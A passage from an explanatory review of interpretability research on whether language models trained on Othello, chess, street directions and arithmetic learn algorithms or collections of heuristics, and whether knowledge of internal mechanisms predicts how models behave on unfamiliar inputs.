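3. Using it enables behaviour related to the feature that survives small changes in circumstances.
4. The state plays a causal role in that behaviour.

Yetman thinks we need representations to explain such robust behaviour in a unified way. A squirrel that reaches a bird feeder under many conditions has some representation of where the feeder is. If our explanation left it out, we would need a separate explanation for each set of conditions. Similarly, one last-digit variable explains why a hundred pairs of two-digit numbers with the same two last digits have sums ending in 5, whereas the full table needs an entry for each pair.

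Yetman's conditions separate representation from lookup better than they separate algorithms from heuristics. A heuristic neuron that fires for answers from 150 to 180 carries information about the answer and helps to produce it, so it might well count as a representation. Yetman also claims only that meeting all four conditions is enough, not that they are necessary.

Others think the answer depends on the level of description. Seiller compares two versions of Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. One version repeatedly takes a remainder, and the other finds each remainder by repeated subtraction. For 48 and 18, the first computes the remainder 12 in one step, and the second computes 48 − 18 = 30 and then 30 − 18 = 12. Every program that implements the subtraction version also implements the remainder version, but the reverse isn't true. So one program can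 implement several algorithms, some more detailed than others. Wu and colleagues similarly argue that a network may have more than one correct abstraction, because the same activations can be divided into directions in different ways.

Some descriptions are still better than others. The two versions of Euclid's method are compatible because one fills in a step of the other, but column addition and the estimate method conflict, since only column addition predicts that removing a carry will turn 95 into 85. Once we limit how complex the mapping may be, there is a fact about which prediction is right for a given model. There is less of a fact about whether the more accurate description should be called an "algorithm", because the answer can change with the level of detail and the length we allow.

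Beckmann and Queloz are more interested in whether a model can understand something while using many different mechanisms. They take understanding to be a grasp of how things are connected and distinguish three kinds. Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of one thing, such as the many ways to refer to the Golden Gate Bridge. State-of-the-world understanding connects things through particular facts and tracks changes. Principled understanding replaces memorised facts with a compact circuit that connects them.

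On this view, a model can have principled understanding of addition and still use heuristics for some sums. Beckmann and Queloz see this parallel use of different mechanisms as a difference between models and people, and as a reason to be careful about when to trust models. Their position is compatible with Yetman's, because they also think experiments can identify the mechanisms. In practice, though, finding a compact circuit in a model doesn't show how much that circuit contributed to a particular answer.

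## Do collections of heuristics fail on unfamiliar inputs?

Many people believe that collections of heuristics fail on unfamiliar inputs and algorithms don't, which is one reason to care which of the two a model uses. Board games and street maps are good tests of this belief because researchers know their rules exactly. They can check every move a model makes and create as many unfamiliar situations as they like.

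### The board inside Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue games of Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. The model receives only the list of squares played so far, with no information about the board or the rules. It has to give a legal next move, but not necessarily a good one.

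The model trained on 20 million games of random legal moves had an illegal move as its top choice 0.01% of the time. Another version, trained on championship games from a collection of about 140,000, chose an illegal move 5.17% of the time.

To check whether the model had memorised its games, Li and colleagues withheld a quarter of the game tree. Othello has four possible opening moves, and they trained a new model on 20 million random games, none of which began with C5. Its error rate on the withheld games was 0.02%. The training games may still have included some of the same board positions, because different orders of moves can lead to the same position. They also included C5 as a later move.

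Li and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probe had an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for probes on an untrained model. They then altered the activations until the probe's output changed for one square. The model's predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the change and 0.12 after, measured against the legal moves on the altered board. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach (2.59 errors before, 0.06 after).

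Othello-GPT therefore seems to work in two stages, first reconstructing the board from the moves and then using the board to find legal moves. The board is an intermediate variable, but we can't infer from its presence how the model carries out either stage.

### Hundreds of local rules

A 2024 analysis of the version trained on random games concluded that both stages probably consist of many separate rules. One early neuron fires when a player has just played A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and it marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. It doesn't respond to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. It also fires in some positions where this marking is wrong, and later layers have to correct it.

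The second stage looks similar. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, between 15 and 18 for each square. The analysis found that 75% of them belong to a group of patterns that one neuron in layers 4 to 6 detects almost without error. It couldn't rule out that the model had also learned a single compact algorithm.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* by fitting a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to each neuron's activity. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

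They then took two patterns that make the same move legal, such as a diagonal and a row, and ablated the neurons for one of them. If the neurons are as specific as the trees suggest, the move's probability should fall only when the move depends on that pattern. For the 48 squares outside the centre, the probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions that depended on that pattern and 8% of those that depended on the other. This is good evidence that the rules affect the model's predictions. But in the other 66% of positions that depended on the ablated pattern, the move kept at least a tenth of its probability, so other parts of the model must support it too.

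It is less clear that these rules are an alternative to an algorithm. A program that checked every square for every pattern would also look like a mass of local rules if it did all the checks at once. Updating the board one move at a time could take 60 consecutive steps, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so many parallel rules may be close to the best a network of this depth can do.

### What happens after a detour

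Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that checking how often a model's next move is legal is a weak test of whether it has learned the rules. They imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. A model that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

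"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposes two stricter tests. The compression test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same position. The distinction test uses continuations that are legal from only one of two positions. Its recall is the share of these continuations that the model allows from that position and rejects from the other.

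Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to the two versions of Othello-GPT and to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions in Manhattan. In a separate experiment, they had each model generate whole games or routes, but sometimes replaced its move with another legal one. The last four columns give the share of games or routes that stayed legal when the replacements were chosen at random.

| Training data | Compression | Distinction recall | No detours | 1% of moves | 10% | 50% |
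|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Manhattan, random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.27 | 100% | 66% | 5% | 1% |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 1.00 | 100% | 99% | 97% | 99% |

The championship model's 66% overstates how well it handles detours, because most of its legal games had none. If each of 60 moves has a 1% chance of replacement, about 55% of games have no detour (0.99⁶⁰). The remaining 11 percentage points of legal games come from the 45% that had a detour, so the model stayed legal in only about a quarter of those. The model trained on random games was nearly perfect however many moves the researchers replaced.

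When the navigation model trained on shortest routes was given new pairs of places, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. But when Vafa and colleagues drew the street map implied by its directions, the map had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. Even the model trained on random walks produced such a map. Adding errors to correct directions at the rate the model made them gave a map much closer to Manhattan's, so the model's mistakes weren't just occasional slips.

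That model passed the compression test for only half of the positions, yet it handled detours almost perfectly until half of its moves were replaced. A model can evidently represent its world inconsistently and still handle many disturbances.

The detours weren't equally unfamiliar to all the models, so these results are weaker evidence of which models learned the rules than they are often taken to be. One Othello model was trained on random legal moves, most of which championship players avoid. That model's success is therefore mainly evidence that its training data covered such moves well. The withheld opening and the unreachable boards are harder tests for it.

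The neuron studies also used models trained on random games. Researchers therefore found hundreds of local rules in the same kind of model that keeps working after detours, which is direct evidence that heuristics don't have to be fragile. We don't know whether the model trained on championship games has fewer rules, less accurate rules or a different mechanism.

### Does the result hold for other models and games?

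*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) defends the claim that models trained on Othello games learn the board. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on the same two sets of games. When trained on the full set of random games, every model chose illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Yuan and Søgaard could also map the models' activations onto each other, with similarities as high as 97%, and they regard this as stronger evidence for a learned board than earlier probes provided.

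Their work replies to Li and colleagues but includes no detour test, so it doesn't address the detour results. The similarity scores are also hard to interpret because they come from models trained on only 20,000 games. On random games, such models still chose an illegal move 24–38% of the time, so two models can apparently have similar activations long before either has learned the rules.

In chess, transformers trained on human games handled random opponents better than those trained on random games, the reverse of what we would expect from Othello. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, had transformers play Black against opponents that made only legal moves, and counted the games in which the model made an illegal move. Against random moves, a model trained on 10 million random games failed in 67% of games, while one trained on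 16 million human games failed in 11%. With 500,000 training games each, the failure rates were 95% and 82%.

Game length may explain part of the difference, because a model trained on good chess could beat a random opponent quickly and have fewer chances to err. The human-trained model failed more often (29%) when White played the moves to which the model assigned the highest probability. Chess also has more ways for a move to be illegal, such as exposing one's own king, and 10 million random games may leave more of them uncovered. Every model Balogh and Jelasity tested made errors, and an opponent that chose moves to provoke illegal replies succeeded in 97% of games against the model trained on 10 million random games.

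### Why many rules can be enough

A collection of rules can handle a new game if its parts are familiar. The model's 20 million Othello training games contain about 1.2 billion moves, and every legal move depends on at least one of the 1,036 patterns, so each pattern appears more than a million times on average. Removing one opening from the training data hardly changes that, since the same patterns occur after the other three openings.

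For the championship data, the average is only about 6,500, and patterns that make bad moves legal will be much rarer. A detour can easily lead to a position where a move's legality depends on one of these rare patterns, and the model may then misjudge the move even if its rules for common patterns are excellent.

Seeing the patterns in training isn't enough to prevent illegal moves, though. Yuan and Søgaard trained models from scratch on 2 million random games, which contained the average pattern more than 100,000 times, and the models still chose illegal moves 8–16% of the time. The harder part may be reconstructing the board. The colour of one disc can depend on a long series of earlier captures, so rules for that stage have to cover many more combinations.

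An algorithm can also fail on an unfamiliar input if it receives the wrong information. When Li and colleagues changed one square in Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board, the model gave moves that were legal on the altered board, but some were illegal on the real one. A perfect procedure for finding legal moves would have done the same if given the altered board. Llama makes a similar mistake with dates when it adds correctly but can't convert the total into the right month. We therefore can't tell from an error on a new input whether the faulty step was a heuristic, or even whether the main operation was at fault.

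### New combinations, longer inputs and changed rules

Inputs can be unfamiliar in several ways, and algorithms and collections of heuristics have different weaknesses in each case. Collections of heuristics handle new combinations of familiar parts most easily. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) gave a transformer the chess position directly, so it didn't have to reconstruct the board. The model's training data excluded all positions with extra pieces, such as three white queens.

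The model's moves were legal 100% of the time on familiar positions, 97% on positions with extra pieces and 90% on artificial boards with up to 15 white knights. Its choice of moves transferred less well. A knight moves the same way however many there are, but the best move depends on the whole position. The model agreed with the first choice of Stockfish, a leading chess engine, on 56% of familiar positions, 30% of those with extra pieces and 2% of the knight boards. Part of the drop may come from positions with several good moves, but on the knight boards the model's move was among Stockfish's top ten only 14% of the time.

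Longer inputs are a different problem, because rules tied to particular positions don't cover positions beyond those seen in training. The small transformer that bound shapes by their position in a list, for instance, did badly on longer lists. But a general procedure can also fail if each extra item requires another consecutive step and the network doesn't have enough layers. Mészáros and colleagues describe a conjecture that transformers cope with longer inputs when the solution can be written as a short program using only operations that are easy for a transformer to implement.

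Experiments on Othello-GPT can't settle the question, because a game lasts at most 60 moves and the model accepts only 59. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the probability the model gives to illegal moves rises during a game and reaches 7.1% near the end. This could be because the model must track a longer history, or because few legal moves remain on a crowded board.

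An algorithm can fail as easily as a heuristic when the rules change. In Horde, a chess variant, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all the pawns. Mészáros and colleagues had to use a version of Stockfish built for chess variants, because the standard version plays for checkmate and White has no king to mate. Standard Stockfish's search is a very clear case of an algorithm, but it pursues the wrong goal in Horde, much as GPT-2 still uses its circuit for later years when the prompt gives years BC.

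## Can knowledge of a mechanism predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs?

Knowing whether a model's mechanism is an algorithm or a collection of heuristics isn't enough to predict how the model will handle unfamiliar inputs. More detailed knowledge might be more useful. If researchers know which variable a model computes on the way to an answer, they can check whether it still computes that variable on a new prompt. They can also try to forecast the model's behaviour on new inputs using only its activations on familiar ones. Forecasting is harder, and the best evidence that it works comes from very small models.

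### Checking that the model still computes the variable

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict which of a model's answers are right. They used the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B and five tasks for which earlier work had proposed at least part of a mechanism:

- Names: give the name that isn't repeated. The variable is whether that name came first or second.
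- Prices: say whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The variables are the results of the two comparisons.
- Countries: give the country of a city.
- Exams: answer multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The only known variable is the position of the chosen option.
- Refusal: avoid naming the book that a Harry Potter passage comes from, after an instruction to pretend not to know the series.

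They then changed the prompts without changing the rule for the right answer, for example by using Chinese names or another currency sign. They picked changes that made Llama less accurate. "Out-of-distribution" here means unlike the prompts used to find the mechanism, so some changed prompts may still resemble Llama's training data.

Their main method is counterfactual simulation. They first use DAS to find the directions in the activations that carry the variable. For the names task, the method then works like this:

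1. Run the model on the new prompt and save the activations along those directions. Suppose the variable should be "second".
2. Take a familiar prompt that the model answered correctly, such as one in which Anna and Tom are at the library and Tom gives away a book. The right answer is "Anna", the first name.
3. Copy the saved activations into the run on the familiar prompt. If they really contain "second", the model should now answer "Tom".
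4. Repeat this with many familiar prompts. The score is the share of runs that give the expected answer, or the average probability of that answer.

A low score suggests the model didn't compute the variable properly on the new prompt, so its answer is less likely to be right.

Value probing takes less computation. The researchers train a linear classifier on familiar prompts to read the variable's value from the same directions, then use its confidence on a new prompt as the score. If the classifier gives "second" a probability of 0.97, the score is 0.97. If it gives the two values probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the score is 0.55, because the activations lie close to the boundary between them.

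### How well the predictions did

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two that don't require a known mechanism. One uses the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its own output. The other trains a probe to separate right answers from wrong ones using the activations at the last token of the prompt, whether or not those activations affect the answer.

The table gives the AUC-ROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For confidence and counterfactual simulation, each cell shows the result for the method's best version.

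| Task and prompts | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, familiar | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.804 | 0.999 |
| Names, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Prices, familiar | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.888 | 0.907 |
| Prices, other currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Countries, familiar | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.603 | 0.924 |
| Countries, examples from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
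| Exams, familiar | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.798 | 0.785 |
| Exams, misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Refusal, familiar | 0.682 | 0.940 | 0.774 | 0.919 |
| Refusal, reworded | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

The ordinary probe does about as well as counterfactual simulation on familiar prompts, but often much worse on changed ones. On a reworded version of the names task it scored 0.444, worse than guessing. Counterfactual simulation came first in eight of the ten changed settings. Value probing was much less reliable.

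Part of the method's advantage comes from how it uses the activations, not only from which ones it uses. In the exam and refusal tasks, the last token carries the causal variable, so the ordinary probe had access to it, but the probe's scores still fell sharply when the prompts changed. The boundary it had learned between right and wrong answers on familiar prompts didn't transfer.

Counterfactual simulation's advantage over confidence also depends on how disruptive the change is. In one version of the countries task, both worked examples in the prompt used cities from the same country. When the cities were in Vietnam, Llama's accuracy fell only from 90% to 89%, and counterfactual simulation scored 0.932 and confidence 0.933. When they were in Suriname, accuracy fell to 72%, and counterfactual simulation scored 0.931 while confidence scored 0.739.

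A variable can affect a model's answer without reliably predicting whether that answer is correct. Huang and colleagues found that some activations in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly even when its final answer is wrong. On date questions, for example, checking Llama's sum would miss the errors it makes when converting that sum into a month.

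### What the methods need in advance

Someone first has to propose the right variables. Huang and colleagues took theirs from earlier studies, then trained DAS on 10,000 pairs of correctly answered prompts. Counterfactual simulation also requires many extra runs for every new prompt. Neither method needs examples of wrong answers, which the ordinary probe does need, and this is an advantage if errors are rare.

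The first step of the simulation uses an expected value for the variable, which can come from the prompt or from the model's own answer. On simple tasks, researchers who work it out from the prompt already know the right answer and could compare it with the model's. If they take it from the model's answer instead, a model that consistently computes the wrong position could pass the test. The near-perfect scores on names are therefore good evidence about the mechanism, but they don't solve a practical problem. The results for countries are more useful, because there the method scores an answer without looking it up.

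A predictor with an AUC-ROC of 0.86 can also produce mostly false alarms when wrong answers are rare. Huang and colleagues used test sets in which half the answers were wrong, but Llama got 91% of the price questions right after the change of currency. At that accuracy, a threshold that flagged 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones would flag 72 wrong answers and 182 right ones out of 1,000.

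Both methods predict only whether an answer is right. When there are two possible answers, predicting that the model will be wrong also tells us which answer it will give, but when the answer is a country, well over a hundred possibilities remain. Predicting which wrong answer the model will give is a stricter test of a mechanism. The original names circuit, for example, missed most of GPT-2's errors.

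### Two rules that fit the same brackets

Counterfactual simulation requires running the model on the new prompt. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried to predict what models would do on a new kind of input from their activations on familiar data alone. They trained 270 small transformers, with one to three layers, to label strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules fitted all the training data:

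- Equal count: the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- Nesting: the counts are equal, and no point in the string has more closing than opening brackets before it.

The training strings satisfied both rules, like "(())", or neither, like "()))". The new strings satisfied only the first rule, so they were out-of-distribution in the sense of actually being absent from the training data. For example, "())(" has two brackets of each kind, but the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones after the third bracket.

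All the models labelled at least 99% of the familiar strings correctly, but they disagreed about the new ones. Some answered "true" if a string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, while others came close to answering "true" only if the brackets were properly nested. A third group, made up of 18 one-layer models, used the heuristic of answering "true" if the first bracket was an opening one.

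The models in the third group can't have relied on that heuristic for familiar strings, because it gets about a quarter of them wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that the heuristic is left over from early training, and that the models suppress it only on the kind of data they were trained on. The researchers trained all 18 models without weight decay, a form of regularisation that tends to remove unused circuits. A circuit study on familiar strings could easily have missed the heuristic, since it had no detectable effect on them.

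### Reading the rule from attention

To predict which rule a model would follow, Li and colleagues looked at how its heads attend from the end of a familiar string. They searched for heads that separate "violations", the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones, from all other positions. A head counts if it gives every violation more attention than every other position, or gives every violation less, on at least 80% of the strings that contain both. A model that follows equal count has no obvious need to separate violations from other positions.

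Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head labelled most of the new strings by the nesting rule. But only 68% of the models that behaved this way had such a head.

But a simpler way to guess a model's rule is to look at how it was trained. Two-layer models, for instance, rarely followed equal count. Li and colleagues compared the predictions on models they hadn't used for fitting. The figures are again AUC-ROC.

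| Basis of the prediction | New models, familiar training settings | New models, unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that track violations | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings were the best predictor when researchers had already seen how other models with the same settings behaved. Without those observations, the settings were almost useless, but the attention patterns still gave some information. The general statistics predicted behaviour as well as the heads that track violations did, so it isn't clear that understanding the pattern was necessary.

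A second experiment used 79 language models that turned English statements into questions. To turn "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into a question, a model should move the main verb's "does" to the front. A model that has learned to move the first auxiliary would produce "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Both rules gave the same result on every training sentence.

Here the predictive sign was a head that attends to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences, and 59 of the 79 models had one. Of those 59, 76% mostly used the correct rule on the new sentences, and they made up 85% of all the models that did. So 53 of the 79 models used the correct rule, and always guessing "correct rule" would have been right 67% of the time. Predicting from whether a model had the head would have been right 72% of the time, which is a small gain. The training settings couldn't have predicted which models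 used the correct rule, because the models differed essentially only in their random starting point and the order of their training data.

### Does a prediction need a correct causal account?

Li and colleagues then tested whether the heads cause the behaviour they predict by making every head in the bracket models spread its attention evenly. Models with a head that attends to violations on the new strings then followed the nesting rule less closely, as expected. Other models had a "sign-matching" head, which attends to violations only if the string ends on one. Those models followed the rule more closely after the change, so their original attention patterns had been interfering with it.

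The reversal depends on how one sorts the heads. Li and colleagues based their predictions on the heads' behaviour on familiar strings, but a quarter of the sign-matching heads switched to favouring violations of the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones. When they sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to weaken the rule. So the attention in the models they flagged often did support the rule.

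The English experiment is a clearer case of prediction without causation. Ablating the heads that attend to the main auxiliary changed the models' use of the correct rule by less than one percentage point on average, and all 59 models still made no errors on familiar sentences.

A pattern can predict a rule without implementing it if training tends to produce both together, just as a falling barometer predicts rain without causing it. Li and colleagues suggest that the sign-matching heads could be side effects of learning the nesting rule, or could malfunction on new data.

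So some useful predictions don't require a correct causal account. But researchers have to check a correlation across a group of models, which in these experiments meant running hundreds of models on the new inputs. The correlation could still fail for a model trained differently, and a researcher with one large model has no such group. A causal account is more useful for predicting the effects of changing the mechanism, or for deciding whether the mechanism produced a particular answer.

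Huang and colleagues found that causal variables were better than other activations at separating right from wrong answers within one model. This doesn't contradict the bracket experiments, which compared whole models, because a correlation could easily hold within a model but not across models.

Causal tests on familiar data have a similar weakness. Evening out the attention lowered the bracket models' accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but often had large effects on new strings, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suspect that backup circuits compensate on familiar inputs but become unreliable elsewhere. An ablation that does nothing on familiar prompts is therefore weak evidence that a component won't matter on unfamiliar ones.

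### Does the same circuit handle every version of a task?

If a model uses different circuits for similar inputs, that could be a warning that it hasn't learned a general procedure. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, turns this idea into a measurement. A "soft circuit" gives each connection in the model a number, the change in performance when that connection is ablated, and keeps all the connections. To compare two versions of a task, Sun ranks the connections by this number for each version and calculates the correlation between the rankings. A model is circuit-stable on a task if

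average K(c_s, c_s′) > ε

for every way of dividing the task that the researcher considers. Here c_s and c_s′ are the soft circuits for two randomly chosen parts of the task, K is the rank correlation, and ε is a chosen threshold.

Sun first tested Gemma 2 2B on addition, divided into 64 parts by the number of digits (one to eight) in each number. At a correlation of 0.6, the parts formed about five groups. Sums with the longer number first fell into a different group from those with it second, although the order doesn't change the answer. Gemma was also more accurate when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points.

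In the second task, phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, evaluated logical expressions. Adding brackets to an expression made only of "not" and a truth value doesn't change its value, but phi-1.5 used significantly different circuits with and without them. Its accuracy fell by 40% when Sun added brackets.

The circuits also differed for expressions that contained "and" as well, but accuracy hardly changed. Sun explains that brackets can change the value of such expressions, so a good model should treat the bracketed and unbracketed versions differently. This is reasonable, but it means that a low correlation can be a good or a bad sign, and we can't tell which without first deciding whether the two kinds of input call for the same computation.

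The third task was to judge whether statements about sport are plausible. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both became more accurate and more circuit-stable when they wrote out their reasoning first. Sun divided these questions at random, so the measure reflects how much the circuit varies between samples of the same task, not between different kinds of question.

In these results, circuit differences and performance differences often occur together, but this is weak evidence that circuits can be used to predict performance. Sun tested few models and chose most of the divisions by hand. Computing the soft circuits also required running the model on the same kinds of input where they were supposed to explain its accuracy. A stronger test would be to measure circuit stability in many models on sums of up to four digits, then predict which models will fail on eight-digit sums.

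### A competition to predict fragile answers

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public test of prediction on olympiad-level mathematics. Entrants receive a problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change to the problem. They must predict whether the model will usually still answer correctly after the change. The changes include rewording the problem, renaming its variables, adding irrelevant information or typing errors, and removing a premise so that no solution exists.

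Small changes to a problem can make even strong models less accurate. In the organisers' examples, rewording one problem lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to 60%, and adding typing errors to another lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60% to 30%. The organisers chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how often it happens.

The proposal describes 150 problems for development and 30 hidden ones for testing, with at least eight models. Štefánik and colleagues tried two simple methods on one 8-billion-parameter model. A probe on the activations at the last input token was right 58% of the time, and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty while it reasoned was right 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. Both estimates vary by 7 to 10 points between test samples, so it is uncertain which method is better.

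The AIMO Interpretability Challenge had no results as of early October 2026. Its website gives 25 October as the deadline for entries, and Štefánik and colleagues plan to publish the final ranking on 1 December. The rules allow entrants to use output probabilities and other statistics that don't require looking inside the model, so a winning entry won't necessarily be evidence for interpretability.

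### Why not just run the model on the new inputs?

The simplest way to find out what a model does on a new kind of input is to try it. A few strings like "())(" would usually have shown which rule a bracket model follows, with less effort and more certainty than studying its attention. The detour tests on Othello and Manhattan found failures without access to the models' activations. All these researchers also use direct tests to check their predictions, including the labels in the mathematics competition.

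Direct testing has limits even when it is easy. If a model passes 300 randomly chosen tests, we can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of such inputs (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05). This doesn't rule out a failure that occurs once in 10,000 inputs, and it applies only to inputs like those in the test. Huang and colleagues point out that a language task has far too many possible prompts to test them all, and that the inputs can change after a model goes into use.

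Internal evidence is most useful when answers are hard to check. Testing a model on new inputs requires knowing the right answers, but counterfactual simulation can flag a doubtful answer to a country question without an answer key. It can do this for each answer as the model produces it, whereas average accuracy on earlier tests doesn't identify which new answers are wrong.

Knowing a mechanism can also help researchers decide what to test. A researcher who knows that models partly use position to match objects to boxes has a reason to try long lists and ask about items in the middle. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which researchers inspected attention patterns, proposed a specific way to mislead the model, and used the resulting failure to support their account of the mechanism. The direct test still provides the proof, but researchers might not have thought to run it without the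 internal evidence.

None of these studies compares internal evidence with direct tests that take the same amount of effort. The mathematics competition could provide such a comparison, because each entry gets up to an hour per problem on eight graphics processors. An entrant could spend that hour having the model solve reworded versions of the problem and checking whether its answers agree. This would be a strong baseline for comparison with the interpretability methods.
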